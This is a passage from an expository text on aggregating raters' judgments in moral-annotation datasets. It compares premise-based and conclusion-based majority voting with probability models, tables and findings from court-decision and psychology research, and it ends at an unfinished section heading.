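To count disagreements between the two procedures, a team needs each rater's answer to every feature question. For each case, the team computes one label by applying the connection rule before the vote and another by applying it after the vote, then checks whether the two labels differ.

Totals for each feature are not enough to show whether there is a split. For the poems, two of the three raters accepted each feature. The totals would be the same if raters 1 and 2 had accepted both features and rater 3 neither, but then two of the three verdicts would be "wrong" and there would be no split. With two features, a small table of how many raters gave each pair of answers supplies the missing information. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) uses such a table to show a split in a committee of seven. The table below gives another example with seven raters.

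| | Consent missing | Consent present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| No harm | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Harm passes by five votes to two and missing consent by four to three, but only three of the seven raters accept both (top left corner). The totals in the margins could be the same if four raters accepted both.

The totals can still rule out some splits. If h of n raters accept harm and c accept missing consent, at least h + c − n accept both. With 11 raters, nine votes for harm and eight for missing consent guarantee that a majority of at least six accept both, so the case can't be a split. With three raters and two required features, a team needs to check only the cases where both features pass by two votes to one. This check is useful for auditing a dataset that published only totals, but a team that still has its rater-level data can skip it.

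Some teams also ask raters for a direct verdict, which may be inconsistent with their other answers. A rater might say that the reading did harm and that consent was missing, but still call it "not wrong". List excludes such raters from his model and notes that this makes contradictions between the majority answers less likely. Real datasets will include such raters, either because they make mistakes or because they don't follow the team's rule.

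The team should probably count the disagreements between the two labels twice. The first count uses verdicts that the team derives from each rater's feature answers. These verdicts always follow the team's rule, so the labels can differ only because the premise-based procedure votes before applying the rule and the conclusion-based procedure votes after. The second count uses the verdicts raters give directly, so it also includes disagreement about the rule. If the second count is much higher, the team should examine its rule before considering how to aggregate. Under an "all required" rule, direct verdicts can also make the conclusion-based label "wrong" when the premise-based label is "not wrong". Miyashita's theorem shows that this can't happen when raters follow the rule, so such a case points to raters using a different rule, a careless answer or a bug in the code.

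Dropping the inconsistent raters is risky because it leaves a panel of people who happen to share the team's rule, and it may leave an even number of them, so that votes can tie. Changing their verdicts without saying so is worse, because it hides evidence that the rule doesn't fit. Blank answers can also prevent a majority. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, a working paper on court decisions, describes "fuzzy" dilemmas, in which a member is silent about one of the reasons. If one rater accepts a feature, one rejects it and one skips it, neither side has a majority. Requiring an answer to every question avoids this.

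A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of how often the two procedures disagree. If the true rate is 10 percent, a random sample of 200 cases will usually contain between 12 and 28 disagreements.

### Measured frequencies

The best count comes from the US Supreme Court, whose judges publish their reasons. Hitt, in *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy* (2016), looked for decisions from 1946 to 2010 in which a majority of the judges voted for an outcome but a majority rejected every reason for it. He first selected likely candidates that had no majority opinion and involved either several legal issues or an unusual alliance of judges. Law students then read the opinions, tabulated the votes in each case, and confirmed 146 such decisions. Hitt's statistical analysis covers 7,417 decisions, so the rate is about 2 percent.

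One of the 146 is *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), in which the Court decided whether a company from Washington, D.C., could sue a Virginia business in federal court. It could if the Constitution already allowed such suits or if Congress had the power to allow them. Two judges accepted only the first ground, three accepted only the second, and four rejected both. The company won five votes to four, although it would have lost a separate vote on each ground. In *Burnham v. Superior Court* (1990), the judges agreed unanimously on the outcome but were divided over the reasons, like the raters in the hospital case. According to *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, the Court's decision in such cases has always been the outcome that most judges voted for, which is the conclusion-based result.

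Hitt's figure is probably too low, because his search could find only decisions with the features he used to select candidates. The working paper used a language model to search for one kind of split, then checked the results by hand. It found 11 decisions missing from Hitt's list, at least two of which came after 2010. Even so, the true rate is probably well below the 20 percent that List's model gives for nine judges with four equally likely patterns, because judges' answers are often linked and many cases don't depend on two separate disputed questions. The splits are also more common in contested areas. They made up about 11 percent of the decisions that struck down an act of Congress, but only about 1.5 percent of the rest.

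Evidence from referendums is less direct. List cites a study of three environmental measures on the California ballot in 1990. Voters passed two and rejected the third, but less than 6 percent of the sampled voters had chosen that combination. Nobody voted on a conclusion that depended on all three measures, so this was not a split. It would have been one if a further decision had required the winning combination and voters had also voted on that decision directly.

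A limited literature search found no count of true split cases in moral annotation. Liu and Xia describe a lack of datasets as an obstacle to measuring splits in general. Two annotation studies measure something related, but neither counts true splits.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four simple codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, pets in apartments and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, and an item with any one of them broke the code. For each of 2,000 items per code, 20 raters said only which of the features it had, and 20 others read the code and said whether the item broke it. The researchers applied the code to each rater's answers in the first group and compared the resulting verdicts with the second group's. The two sets of verdicts differed significantly on 3.5 percent of the comments and 37.8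 percent of the meals, and the verdicts derived from features were harsher on average.

The gap shows that people answer differently when asked about features than when asked about a violation. It does not show a difference between the two aggregation procedures, because the researchers never took a majority vote on each feature. For a labeling team, the effect of asking about features may work against the one in Miyashita's theorem. Under an "any one suffices" rule, voting on features makes labels more lenient, but asking about features seems to make raters harsher, so the resulting labels could be more lenient or harsher overall. The second group also gave yes-or-no answers on the features behind each verdict, so a team with those answers could count how often the two procedures disagree.

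*Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi et al., 2026) reports a much larger difference. It studied 600 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A language model extracted features such as harm and intent from the comments, and a program combined them, giving more weight to comments that the model rated as better argued. The resulting verdicts differed from the forum's in 62 percent of the posts. But the forum's verdict is the label on the highest-scoring comment, not the majority view. The researchers also chose posts with high disagreement and applied their own rule, which the commenters had never seen. Any of these choices could account for much of the 62 percent, so the figure is not a good estimate of how often the two procedures would disagree on another team's data.

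## Which procedure is right more often when raters judge independently

Under an "all required" rule, every split case has a premise-based label of "wrong" and a conclusion-based label of "not wrong". The premise-based label is correct if the act really was wrong, and otherwise the conclusion-based label is correct. The premise-based procedure is therefore right more often if more than half of the split cases are acts that really are wrong. A team can't count these acts because it doesn't know the correct labels, but it can calculate their proportion from assumptions about its raters and cases.

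### The model

Bovens and Rabinowicz made this calculation for the dean's decision about tenure, and their model carries over directly to moral cases. The rule for the poems, for example, requires both harm and missing consent. The model assumes that both questions have correct answers and that each feature is present in a given case with probability q, independently of the other. An odd number n of raters judge the case, and each has the same competence p, above one half, on both features. The value of p does not depend on whether the feature is present, whether other raters are right, or whether the same rater is right about the other feature. All raters apply the rule correctly.

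p describes the raters and q describes the cases. In the dean's example, q is low at a demanding university, where few candidates teach well enough or do good enough research. In a labeling project, q is low if most acts in the batch are harmless and most of the people affected agreed to them.

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that Condorcet's theorem still holds if raters differ in competence, provided that their average competence is above one half. It also holds if opinion leaders influence them a little. Shared biases and strategic answers can change the comparison between the two procedures more.

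### Accuracy in each kind of case

Both features are present with probability q², only harm with probability q(1 − q), only missing consent with probability q(1 − q), and neither with probability (1 − q)².

As before, M(x) is the probability that a majority of raters do something that each does independently with probability x. For three raters, M(x) = 3x² − 2x³, so the majority is right about a given feature with probability M(p), or 0.648 if p is 0.6.

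If both features are present, the premise-based label is correct only if the majority is right about both, which has probability M(p)². If there was harm but the person consented, the correct label is "not wrong", and the premise-based label is incorrect only if the majority rightly finds harm but mistakenly finds that consent was missing. This has probability M(p)(1 − M(p)). If neither feature is present, the label is incorrect only if the majority is mistaken about both, which has probability (1 − M(p))².

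The same reasoning, with p in place of M(p), gives the probability that a single rater's verdict is correct. Applying M to that probability gives the accuracy of the conclusion-based procedure.

| Features present | Probability | Premise-based label correct | One rater's verdict correct | Conclusion-based label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | q² | M(p)² | p² | M(p²) |
| Only harm, or only missing consent | 2q(1 − q) | 1 − M(p)(1 − M(p)) | 1 − p(1 − p) | M(1 − p(1 − p)) |
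| Neither | (1 − q)² | 1 − (1 − M(p))² | 1 − (1 − p)² | M(1 − (1 − p)²) |

Each procedure's overall accuracy is the average of its entries, weighted by the probabilities in the second column. With q = 0.5, the premise-based average simplifies to (1 + M(p)²)/2. The next table gives the results for three raters and q = 0.5.

| Features present | Share of cases | Premise-based, p = 0.6 | Conclusion-based, p = 0.6 | Premise-based, p = 0.8 | Conclusion-based, p = 0.8 |
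|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 0.420 | 0.295 | 0.803 | 0.705 |
| Only one | 50% | 0.772 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.931 |
| Neither | 25% | 0.876 | 0.931 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| All cases | 100% | 0.710 | 0.734 | 0.901 | 0.891 |

The conclusion-based procedure is right slightly more often when raters are weak (by 2.4 percentage points at p = 0.6), and the premise-based procedure is right slightly more often when they are good (by 1.1 points at p = 0.8). The procedures differ much more within each kind of case. At p = 0.6, the premise-based procedure catches 42 percent of the wrong acts and the conclusion-based procedure catches 30 percent.

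Overall accuracy can also be misleading. Three quarters of the acts in this example are not wrong, so a team that labeled every act "not wrong" would be right 75 percent of the time. That beats either procedure's accuracy at p = 0.6, but the dataset would be useless. The conclusion-based procedure scores higher than the premise-based one at p = 0.6 partly because it comes closer to labeling every act "not wrong."

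### Correct verdicts from mistaken answers

Suppose reading the poems did humiliate the flatmate, but she had told her friend to go ahead. The correct verdict is "not wrong". A rater can reach it by getting both features right, which has probability 0.36 if p is 0.6. A rater who recognizes the permission but misses the humiliation also reaches it (0.24), and so does one who misses both (0.16). The total is 0.76, more than half of it from raters who made at least one mistake.

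The conclusion-based procedure counts all of these verdicts as votes for "not wrong", and taking the majority of three raises the chance of a correct verdict from 0.76 to 0.855. In the premise-based procedure, majorities can also reach a correct verdict by mistake, but less often, because they make fewer mistakes about each feature than single raters do. When both features are present, a mistake about either one makes a rater's verdict "not wrong", so only 36 percent of raters recognize that the act is wrong, and a majority of three recognizes it only 29.5 percent of the time.

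Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore distinguish between being right for any reason and being right for the right reasons. The premise-based procedure is right for the right reasons when the majority is correct about each feature, which has probability M(p)². For the conclusion-based procedure, they require a majority of raters to each be correct about both features, which has probability M(p²). Neither formula depends on which features are present, so q has no effect. With three raters, the probability is 0.420 for the premise-based procedure and 0.295 for the conclusion-based procedure at p = 0.6, and 0.803 and 0.705 respectively at p = 0.8.

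On this measure the premise-based procedure never does worse than the conclusion-based one. If most raters are right about both features, then most are right about harm and most are right about consent. The converse fails when too few raters belong to both of these majorities, as happens with the poems. With three raters the premise-based procedure's advantage is at most about 13 percentage points. With 101 raters and p = 0.6, it scores about 0.96 and the conclusion-based procedure scores about 0.002.

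Whether a team should care about this measure depends on what it publishes. If the dataset lists harm and missing consent as the grounds for a label, a mistaken feature is an error in the data even when the verdict is correct. If the dataset contains only verdicts, nobody will see the mistaken features. Bovens and Rabinowicz draw a similar contrast between two views of knowledge. The classical view requires a true belief based on the right reasons, which favors voting on the premises. The reliabilist view requires a true belief that comes from a reliable method, so the conclusion-based procedure can sometimes produce more knowledge.

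### Where the advantage changes sides

For three raters, the point at which the premise-based procedure becomes more accurate has a simple derivation. A split among three raters always has the same pattern as the poems, so each feature passes by two votes to one. One "yes" and one "no" cancel out, since all raters are equally competent, so the evidence for each feature amounts to a single "yes". By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the feature is present are then

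$$\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With q = 0.5, each feature is present with probability p, and both are present with probability p². At p = 0.6, 36 percent of split cases are wrong acts, so the conclusion-based label is usually correct. At p = 0.8, 64 percent are wrong acts, so the premise-based label is usually correct. The two procedures are equally accurate when p² = 0.5, which is when p is about 0.707.

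For other values of q, the premise-based procedure is more accurate if the odds above exceed 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This requires a rater competence of at least 0.85 if each feature is present in 30 percent of cases, and at least 0.91 if each is present in 20 percent. If each is present in more than 71 percent, the premise-based procedure is more accurate for any competence above one half.

With larger panels, the premise-based procedure overtakes the conclusion-based procedure at a lower level of rater competence. With 11 raters and q = 0.5, the crossover falls from 0.707 to about 0.59. At p = 0.6, the premise-based procedure is then right in 78.4 percent of cases and the conclusion-based procedure in 77.6 percent. This agrees with Bovens and Rabinowicz, who report that the conclusion-based procedure generally does better with few raters, low competence and features that are seldom present,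 and that the premise-based procedure does better in most other conditions.

Moral annotation often uses small panels, a condition that favors the conclusion-based procedure. Panels of three raters per case are common, and a two-to-one vote is weak evidence for a feature when each rater is right only 60 percent of the time. The premise-based procedure treats such a feature as established and combines it with another supported by equally weak evidence. *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decision* (2004) considers a premise-based variant that takes the size of the majorities into account.

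Under an "any one suffices" rule, q has the opposite effect, because the premise-based label on a split case is now the lenient one and is correct only if both features are absent. The formula for three raters still applies, with q and 1 − q exchanged. So if deception and broken promises are each present in 20 percent of cases, and either makes an act wrong, the premise-based procedure is more accurate for any competence above one half. Under an "all required" rule, the same 20 percent would favor the conclusion-based procedure unless the raters were very good, so a team can't choose between the procedures based on rater quality alone.

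### What happens as panels grow

When both features are present, each rater correctly judges the act to be wrong with probability p². By Condorcet's theorem, the majority verdict in a large panel is almost certain to be correct if p² is above one half, and almost certain to be incorrect if it is below. The threshold is again p = √0.5, or about 0.707, but this time it holds for any value of q.

Raters with a competence of 0.6 are better than chance on each feature, yet adding more of them makes the conclusion-based procedure worse at recognizing wrong acts. The share it recognizes falls from 36 percent with one rater to 29.5 percent with three, 16.6 percent with 11, and about 0.2 percent with 101. Overall accuracy with q = 0.5 rises at first, because larger panels are better at recognizing acts that aren't wrong, but then falls to about 75 percent. The premise-based procedure reaches about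 98 percent with 101 raters, since M(p) approaches 1 as the panel grows whenever p is above one half.

List worked out the limits for both kinds of rule. In the table, 1 means that the probability of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows, and 0 means that it approaches zero.

| Competence on each feature | "All required" rule | "Any one suffices" rule | Premise-based: right verdict | Premise-based: right reasons | Conclusion-based: right verdict | Conclusion-based: right reasons |
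|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.707 | both present | both absent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.707 | at least one absent | at least one present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 0.707 | any case | any case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The columns for the two rules mirror each other because an act is innocent under an "any one suffices" rule only if every feature is absent. Suppose a man neither deceived anyone nor broke a promise, and each rater's competence is 0.6. Only 36 percent of raters will clear him of both charges. The rest will find at least one of them true, so a large panel will almost certainly label his act "wrong". If the team instead put each charge to a separate vote, a large panel would almost certainly reject both.

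When the conclusion-based procedure's accuracy approaches 1 as the panel grows because at least one feature is absent (or, under the other rule, present), it does so faster than the premise-based procedure's. Under an "all required" rule, the conclusion-based label is never harsher than the premise-based label, so it is at least as accurate on innocent acts for every panel size. List notes a similar finding by Grofman in 1985 that splitting a conjunction into separate votes helps groups recognize true conjunctions but not reject false ones.

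List also allows competence to differ between features. The proof for wrong acts then depends on the product of the two competences. If raters judge harm correctly 80 percent of the time and consent 60 percent of the time, the product is 0.48. Because this is below one half, a large panel voting on verdicts will miss nearly every wrong act. Adding more features lowers the product further.

These results depend on each rater's answers being independent across features. If each rater is right about both features or about neither, the threshold falls to one half.

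### Giving the verdict some weight

A team could also count votes on both the premises and the verdict. *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2009) studies a family of methods that lie between the two procedures, and how often each gets the verdict right, whether or not it gets the premises right. Each method averages the raters' answers and chooses the consistent set of answers closest to that average. A number t sets how much the verdicts count when measuring the distance.

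Each feature's score is its "yes" votes minus its "no" votes, plus t times the margin of "wrong" over "not wrong" verdicts, where t is the weight given to the verdict. Under an "all required" rule, the label is "wrong" if every feature's score is positive. Setting t = 0 gives the premise-based procedure, and as t grows without limit the method becomes the conclusion-based procedure. Setting t = 1 gives the majority fusion operator, which gives the verdict the same weight as a single feature.

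Suppose three of seven raters accept both features, two accept only harm and two accept only missing consent. Each feature is ahead by three votes, while "wrong" is behind by one. The result for each feature is therefore 3 − t, so the label is "wrong" for any t below 3. The fusion operator gives the same label as the premise-based procedure because the majorities for the features are larger than the majority against "wrong".

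In a large panel judging a wrong act, each feature's lead is close to 2p − 1 as a share of the panel, and the lead for "wrong" is close to 2p² − 1. The label is then almost certainly correct if

$$(2p-1)+t(2p^2-1)>0$$

For t = 0, this requires competence above 0.5. For t = 1, it requires p² + p > 1, or competence above about 0.618. As t grows without limit, the threshold approaches 0.707. Giving the verdict any weight raises the competence that a large panel needs. Below the threshold, a large panel is right only about acts that aren't wrong, so its accuracy approaches 1 − q². With q = 0.5, that is 75 percent, which a team could also get by labeling everything "not wrong".

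Hartmann and colleagues find that methods that give more weight to raters' verdicts do better in small groups of weak raters. With few raters, a feature can pass the vote by chance, and the premise-based procedure then falsely labels too many items "wrong". They still recommend voting on the features unless the group is quite small and its members are barely competent. Many labeling teams can't rule out that their own raters fit this exception.

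They also compare these methods with a decision-maker who knows p and q and uses Bayes' theorem to choose the more probable verdict. No method can be right more often. With 11 raters and q = 0.7, the premise-based procedure is right almost as often for typical levels of competence.

With three raters, q = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the Bayesian decision-maker labels an act "wrong" exactly when both features pass, so the premise-based procedure is optimal. At p = 0.6, the best policy is to label an act "wrong" only if all three raters accept both features. Its accuracy is about 75.4 percent, hardly better than the 75 percent from labeling everything "not wrong". With three such weak raters, choosing the right procedure can do little to improve overall accuracy, and better instructions or more raters would help more.

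A team rarely knows its raters' competence, so Hartmann and colleagues also tested what happens when the Bayesian decision-maker misjudges it. In their tests with 11 raters, overestimating competence did little harm. A decision-maker who trusts the raters too much follows the majority on each feature, as in the premise-based procedure. Underestimating competence made the verdicts much less reliable.

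The other test used features that tend to occur together, such as harm and missing consent in a collection of stories about bullying. With seven raters, the premise-based end of the range still did best at a competence of two thirds, while at 0.6 a little weight on the verdict helped. Links between the features made only a modest difference. Because the raters' errors remained independent, the test does not show what happens when those errors are linked.

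### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far every incorrect label has counted equally, but calling an innocent act wrong may be worse than missing a wrong one, or the reverse. *The doctrinal paradox* compares the procedures by two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of wrong acts that get the label "not wrong". The false positive rate is the share of innocent acts that get the label "wrong", calculated only for acts with exactly one of the two features, which are the hardest innocent acts to label correctly.

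If the two error rates have equal weight, the premise-based procedure is better for every odd panel of at least three raters and every competence above one half. With three raters at p = 0.6, it misses 58.0 percent of wrong acts and condemns 22.8 percent of acts with one feature, an average of 40.4 percent. The conclusion-based procedure misses 70.5 percent and condemns 14.5 percent, an average of 42.5 percent. The premise-based procedure still makes more errors in total in this case, as the earlier result showed.

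Both results are correct, and they differ because they assume different mixtures of cases. Averaging the two rates treats half of all acts as wrong and the other half as having exactly one feature. In the earlier example, only a quarter of the acts were wrong, so missing them had less effect on the total. A team that wants its labels to be right as often as possible should use the mixture it expects in its data, but one that cares equally about finding wrong acts and clearing innocent ones, however rare the wrong acts are, has a reason to compare the rates instead.

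A team can also weight the two errors differently, with weight w on false positives and 1 − w on false negatives. With three raters, the premise-based procedure has the lower weighted error if and only if the raters' competence p is greater than w. If the team considers a false "wrong" twice as bad as a missed one, w is 2/3, so p must be above 2/3. With larger panels, a competence somewhat below w is enough.

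The paper also considers a rule between the two procedures, which it calls path-based. This rule labels an act "wrong" if the raters who accept both features outnumber those who deny harm and also outnumber those who deny that consent was missing. With three or five raters, it always gives the same label as the conclusion-based procedure. In larger panels, any of the three rules can be best if false positives have more weight. *Optimal Decision Rules for the Discursive Dilemma* (Alabert, Farré and Montes, 2023) extends the search to all rules that meet some mild conditions, again minimizing a combination of the two error probabilities.

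Hartmann and colleagues used a different method to account for some errors being worse than others. They gave a correct verdict a value of 1, a missed wrong act 0, and a false "wrong" verdict either −0.5 or −1. With 11 raters and both p and q at 0.7, the premise-based procedure still had the highest expected value. But almost half of the acts in this example were wrong, which favors the procedure that finds more of them. The result may not hold for a dataset in which wrong acts are rare.

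### Getting every feature right

Some teams need correct answers on every feature as well as a correct verdict. Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, give two reasons a group might want this. If an employer turns down an unsuitable applicant for a mistaken reason, the applicant can contest the decision and force a costly review. If a referee rejects a bad paper because of an error that isn't there, the editor may stop trusting the referee. Similar problems can arise when a dataset is published with the reasons for its labels, since a critic who finds a false reason may doubt the label too.

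In *Democratic answers to complex questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) compare the procedures on this task using a modified conclusion-based vote, because an ordinary one gives no answers about the features. The modified version chooses a complete set of answers only if more than half of the raters gave exactly that set. If no set has a majority, there is no result, which Bovens and Rabinowicz count as a failure. Hartmann and Sprenger consider this comparison unfair because a method that often returns no result will look unreliable.

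They suggest plurality voting on whole sets of answers as a better rival. Each rater's answers to all the features count as one vote, and the set with the most votes wins, even without a majority. If sets tie, the winner is the one backed by the lowest-numbered rater among their supporters. For the poems, every rater gave a different set, so rater 1 decides and the label is "wrong". If rater 2 had come first on the list, the label would have been "not wrong". With three raters, such ties will be common.

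Plurality voting can disagree with the premise-based procedure even without a tie. Suppose that three of seven raters find only harm, two find only missing consent and two find both. Harm passes by five votes to two and missing consent by four to three, so the premise-based label is "wrong". But plurality voting picks the most common set of answers, "harm, with consent", which leads to the label "not wrong".

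The premise-based procedure's advantage depends considerably on which procedure it is compared with. With three raters and p = 0.6, it gets both features right with probability 0.420, compared with 0.295 for the modified conclusion-based procedure and 0.392 for plurality voting. Letting ties produce a result, as plurality voting does, removes more than three quarters of the modified conclusion-based procedure's shortfall. Hartmann and Sprenger likewise report that plurality voting is often only slightly less reliable than the premise-based procedure.

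The premise-based procedure still does better, and Hartmann and Sprenger prove a much more general result. Among all unbiased procedures, the premise-based procedure has the highest probability of getting every feature right, for any number of raters and any competence above one half. This holds regardless of how many features there are, how common they are, or whether some tend to occur together. A procedure is unbiased if it does not favor either answer to a feature question. For example, if a team changes "Was consent missing?" to "Was consent present?" and every rater's answer reverses, an unbiased procedure must reverse the group's answer to that question and leave its other answers about the features unchanged.

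The proof uses the fact that reversing questions can turn any situation into any other. For example, "harm without consent" becomes "harm with consent" if the consent question is reversed. Raters are equally competent under both wordings, so an unbiased procedure must be equally reliable in every situation. Its overall reliability therefore can't depend on how common each situation is.

An unbiased procedure is equally reliable on every mixture of cases, so it is enough to find the best procedure for one convenient mixture. Hartmann and Sprenger choose the mixture in which all situations are equally likely, which means nothing is known in advance about any feature. Each rater's answer is independent evidence that is more likely to be right than wrong. The most probable answer to each question is therefore the one that most raters gave. The premise-based procedure returns these answers, so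 no procedure can do better on this mixture, and no unbiased procedure can do better on any other.

The restriction to unbiased procedures matters when features are rare. Suppose that each feature is present in only 10 percent of cases, independently of the other. A team that always answers "no harm, consent present" will get both features right in 81 percent of cases. Three raters with a competence of 0.6 using the premise-based procedure will do so in only 42 percent. A sensible team would still use its raters, but it might require all three votes instead of two before accepting a rare feature. The theorem doesn't cover such a rule, because the rule treats "yes" and "no" differently. Hartmann and Sprenger defend the restriction by arguing that using prior probabilities would turn the problem into one of combining probabilities instead of judgments.

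Equal competence matters too. If one rater is right about a feature 95 percent of the time and two others are right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right only 81.6 percent of the time. A team that knew this would be right more often if it followed the best rater.

The theorem also does not cover getting only the verdict right, so it is compatible with the conclusion-based procedure's advantage among three weak raters. Hartmann and Sprenger also suggest plurality voting when the whole set of answers needs considerable support within the group.

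## How biased, linked and strategic judgments change the comparison

The results for independent raters assumed that each rater is right about each feature more often than not, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that everyone answers honestly. Moral judgments can violate any of these assumptions, and the violations don't all favor the same procedure.

### A mistake that most raters share

Suppose again that an act is wrong only if it caused harm and the person harmed had not consented. A teenager shaves his brother's head at a charity event, and the brother ends up in tears. The brother had signed up for this, so the correct label is "not wrong", but the description mentions his consent only in passing. Each rater recognizes the harm with probability 0.8, but 55 percent of raters wrongly conclude that he had not consented.

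In a large panel, about 80 percent of raters vote that harm is present and about 55 percent that consent is missing, so premise-based aggregation incorrectly labels the act "wrong". A rater judges the act wrong only if they accept both features. If the two answers are independent, this happens with probability 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44, so a large panel that votes on the verdict will correctly label the act "not wrong".

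| Probability of the correct label | 1 rater | 3 raters | 11 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | 56% | 49% | 37% | 16% |
| Conclusion-based | 56% | 59% | 66% | 89% |

The conclusion-based procedure is right here partly by luck. Of all raters, 56 percent vote "not wrong", but only 36 percent recognize both the harm and the consent. The other 20 percent overlook the harm. If everyone had noticed the harm, 55 percent would have judged the act wrong and both procedures would have failed. More generally, if a share h of raters see the harm and a share b wrongly think consent was missing, the conclusion-based label fails in a large panel only when h × b is above one half. When h is 0.8, this means b must exceed 62.5 percent.

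Now suppose the brother never agreed, but the description shows him sitting quietly in the chair, and only 45 percent of raters realize that consent was missing. The act is wrong, but both procedures usually give the wrong label. The premise-based procedure tends to fail because most raters don't mark consent as missing, and the conclusion-based procedure because only 0.8 × 0.45 = 36 percent of raters judge the act wrong. With three raters, the premise-based procedure gives the right label 38 percent of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 30 percent. With 101 raters, these figures fall to about 16 percent and 0.2 percent.

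If 55 percent had realized that consent was missing, a large panel would have got the label right by voting on features and wrong by voting on verdicts. So under an "all required" rule, raters who imagine features harm the premise-based procedure more, and raters who overlook them harm the conclusion-based one more. Under an "any one suffices" rule, the reverse is true. Agreement statistics won't reveal either bias, because raters can agree just as strongly when they are wrong as when they are right. To detect it, the team would have to test its raters on cases whose answers it already knows.

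### Cases that mislead

Most panels are probably not biased in the same direction on every case, because some descriptions are clear and others mislead nearly everyone. Dietrich and List model this by letting competence vary from case to case. They define raters as tending to be competent on a question if a competence of ½ + ε is at least as likely as a competence of ½ − ε for every ε > 0. They also treat shared evidence and other common influences as part of the case, so only the remaining differences between raters have to be independent.

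Under these weaker assumptions, a larger panel is still at least as accurate as a smaller one, but its accuracy no longer approaches certainty. Suppose each rater is right about consent with probability 0.7 in 70 percent of cases, and with probability 0.3 in the other 30 percent, where the description is misleading. One rater is right 58 percent of the time, and a majority of three is right 61 percent of the time. A panel of any size is right at most 70 percent of the time, because adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong in the misleading cases.

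The condition can hold for every feature and still fail for the verdict. If raters always have a 0.6 probability of judging each feature correctly, they recognize a wrong act with probability 0.36. For the condition to hold for the verdict, a competence of 0.64 would have to be at least as common as one of 0.36, but a competence of 0.64 never occurs, because the probability of a correct verdict on an innocent act is 0.76 or 0.84. The theorem therefore supports adding raters to a vote on features, but not to a vote on verdicts. As the independent-rater results showed, adding raters to a verdict vote can make the group less likely to recognize wrong acts.

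### Raters who are right about everything or nothing

A rater's answers about harm and consent may also be linked. List considers the extreme case where a rater is right about one feature exactly when right about the other, perhaps because some raters read the whole description and others skim it. The two procedures then always agree. If both features are present, or neither is, a rater is as likely to reach the correct verdict as to judge each feature correctly, so Condorcet's theorem applies directly to the vote on the verdict. If only one is present, every rater votes "not wrong", including those who are mistaken about both features.

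Real links are likely to be weaker than this. The table shows three raters with a competence of 0.6 on each feature. In the middle row, a rater is right about both features with probability 0.45 and wrong about both with probability 0.25.

| Link between a rater's two answers | Wrong acts recognized, premise-based | Wrong acts recognized, conclusion-based | Acts with neither feature labeled "wrong", premise-based | Acts with neither feature labeled "wrong", conclusion-based |
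|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 30% | 12% | 7% |
| Partial | 49% | 43% | 19% | 16% |
| Complete | 65% | 65% | 35% | 35% |

Linked answers help both procedures recognize wrong acts, especially the conclusion-based procedure. Acts with only one feature are also judged correctly more often, because fewer raters accept both features. Acts with neither feature are judged correctly less often. When the answers are independent, a rater who mistakenly sees harm will often notice that there was consent, and so still reach the right verdict. A rater who is mistaken about both features will call the act wrong.

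A rater's two answers can also be linked because the rater's general impression of an act affects both. Someone who dislikes the teenager may see both harm and missing consent, and someone who likes him may see neither. If all raters answered this way, the procedures would again agree. But when an act had only one of the two features, the majority would always be wrong about one of them, so the dataset would contain a false reason for every such act, even when the label was correct.

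### Feature answers that follow the verdict

The premise-based procedure is supposed to move from reasons to a verdict. Some psychological experiments suggest that people also move in the opposite direction.

The best-known experiment is from the philosopher Joshua Knobe's *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). Knobe gave one of two short stories to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one, the chairman of a company hears that a new program will raise profits and harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profits. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. The other story is the same, including the chairman's indifference to the environment, except that the program helps the environment. Knobe asked whether the chairman had brought about the side effect intentionally. Of those who read about the harm, 82 percent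 said yes, compared with 23 percent of those who read about the benefit.

*Many Labs 2* (2018), an international project, repeated Knobe's experiment with about 8,000 people and found a somewhat larger effect than he had.

Judgments about causes show a similar pattern. In *Culpable Causation* (1992), Mark Alicke described a young man who speeds home and has an accident that something else, such as oil on the road, also helped cause. Some participants read that he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others that he wanted to hide a vial of cocaine from them. The second group was more likely to name him as the main cause of the accident, although his reason for hurrying did not affect how the cars collided.

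Researchers disagree about whether these results show a bias. Alicke thinks they do, because people who want to blame someone exaggerate that person's role. Knobe thinks moral considerations are part of how people ordinarily use the word "intentionally", so his participants need not have made any mistake. Which view is right matters to a labeling team that wants to know whether its raters are competent. But both views imply that "Did he do it on purpose?" and "Did he cause it?" are partly questions about whether he acted badly, so a vote on them is partly a vote on the verdict.

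The order of questions can also affect verdicts. Balagopalan and colleagues describe a study by Simon and Mahan in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated how likely it was that he had committed the act. They also describe experiments by Holyoak and others in which people started with mixed views of the facts, began to favor one verdict, and then shifted their views to support it.

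If raters choose a verdict first and then find features to fit it, some split cases arise by chance. Suppose one of three raters decides that an act is wrong and therefore accepts both features. The other two decide that it is not wrong, and each picks one feature to deny. If they deny the same feature, it fails and the premise-based label is "not wrong". If they deny different ones, both features pass by two votes to one and the label is "wrong", which contradicts the majority's verdict. This happens half the time if the two raters pick at random.

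Such raters remove most of the advantage that the premise-based procedure had in the independent-rater model. That advantage came from correcting mistakes about harm and consent separately before combining the answers. A rater who starts from the verdict gives two answers that reflect one judgment, so there are no separate mistakes to correct. The experiments show that raters can do this when judging intention and causation, but not how often they do it when judging simpler features, such as whether someone signed a form.

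### Asking about facts and asking about rules

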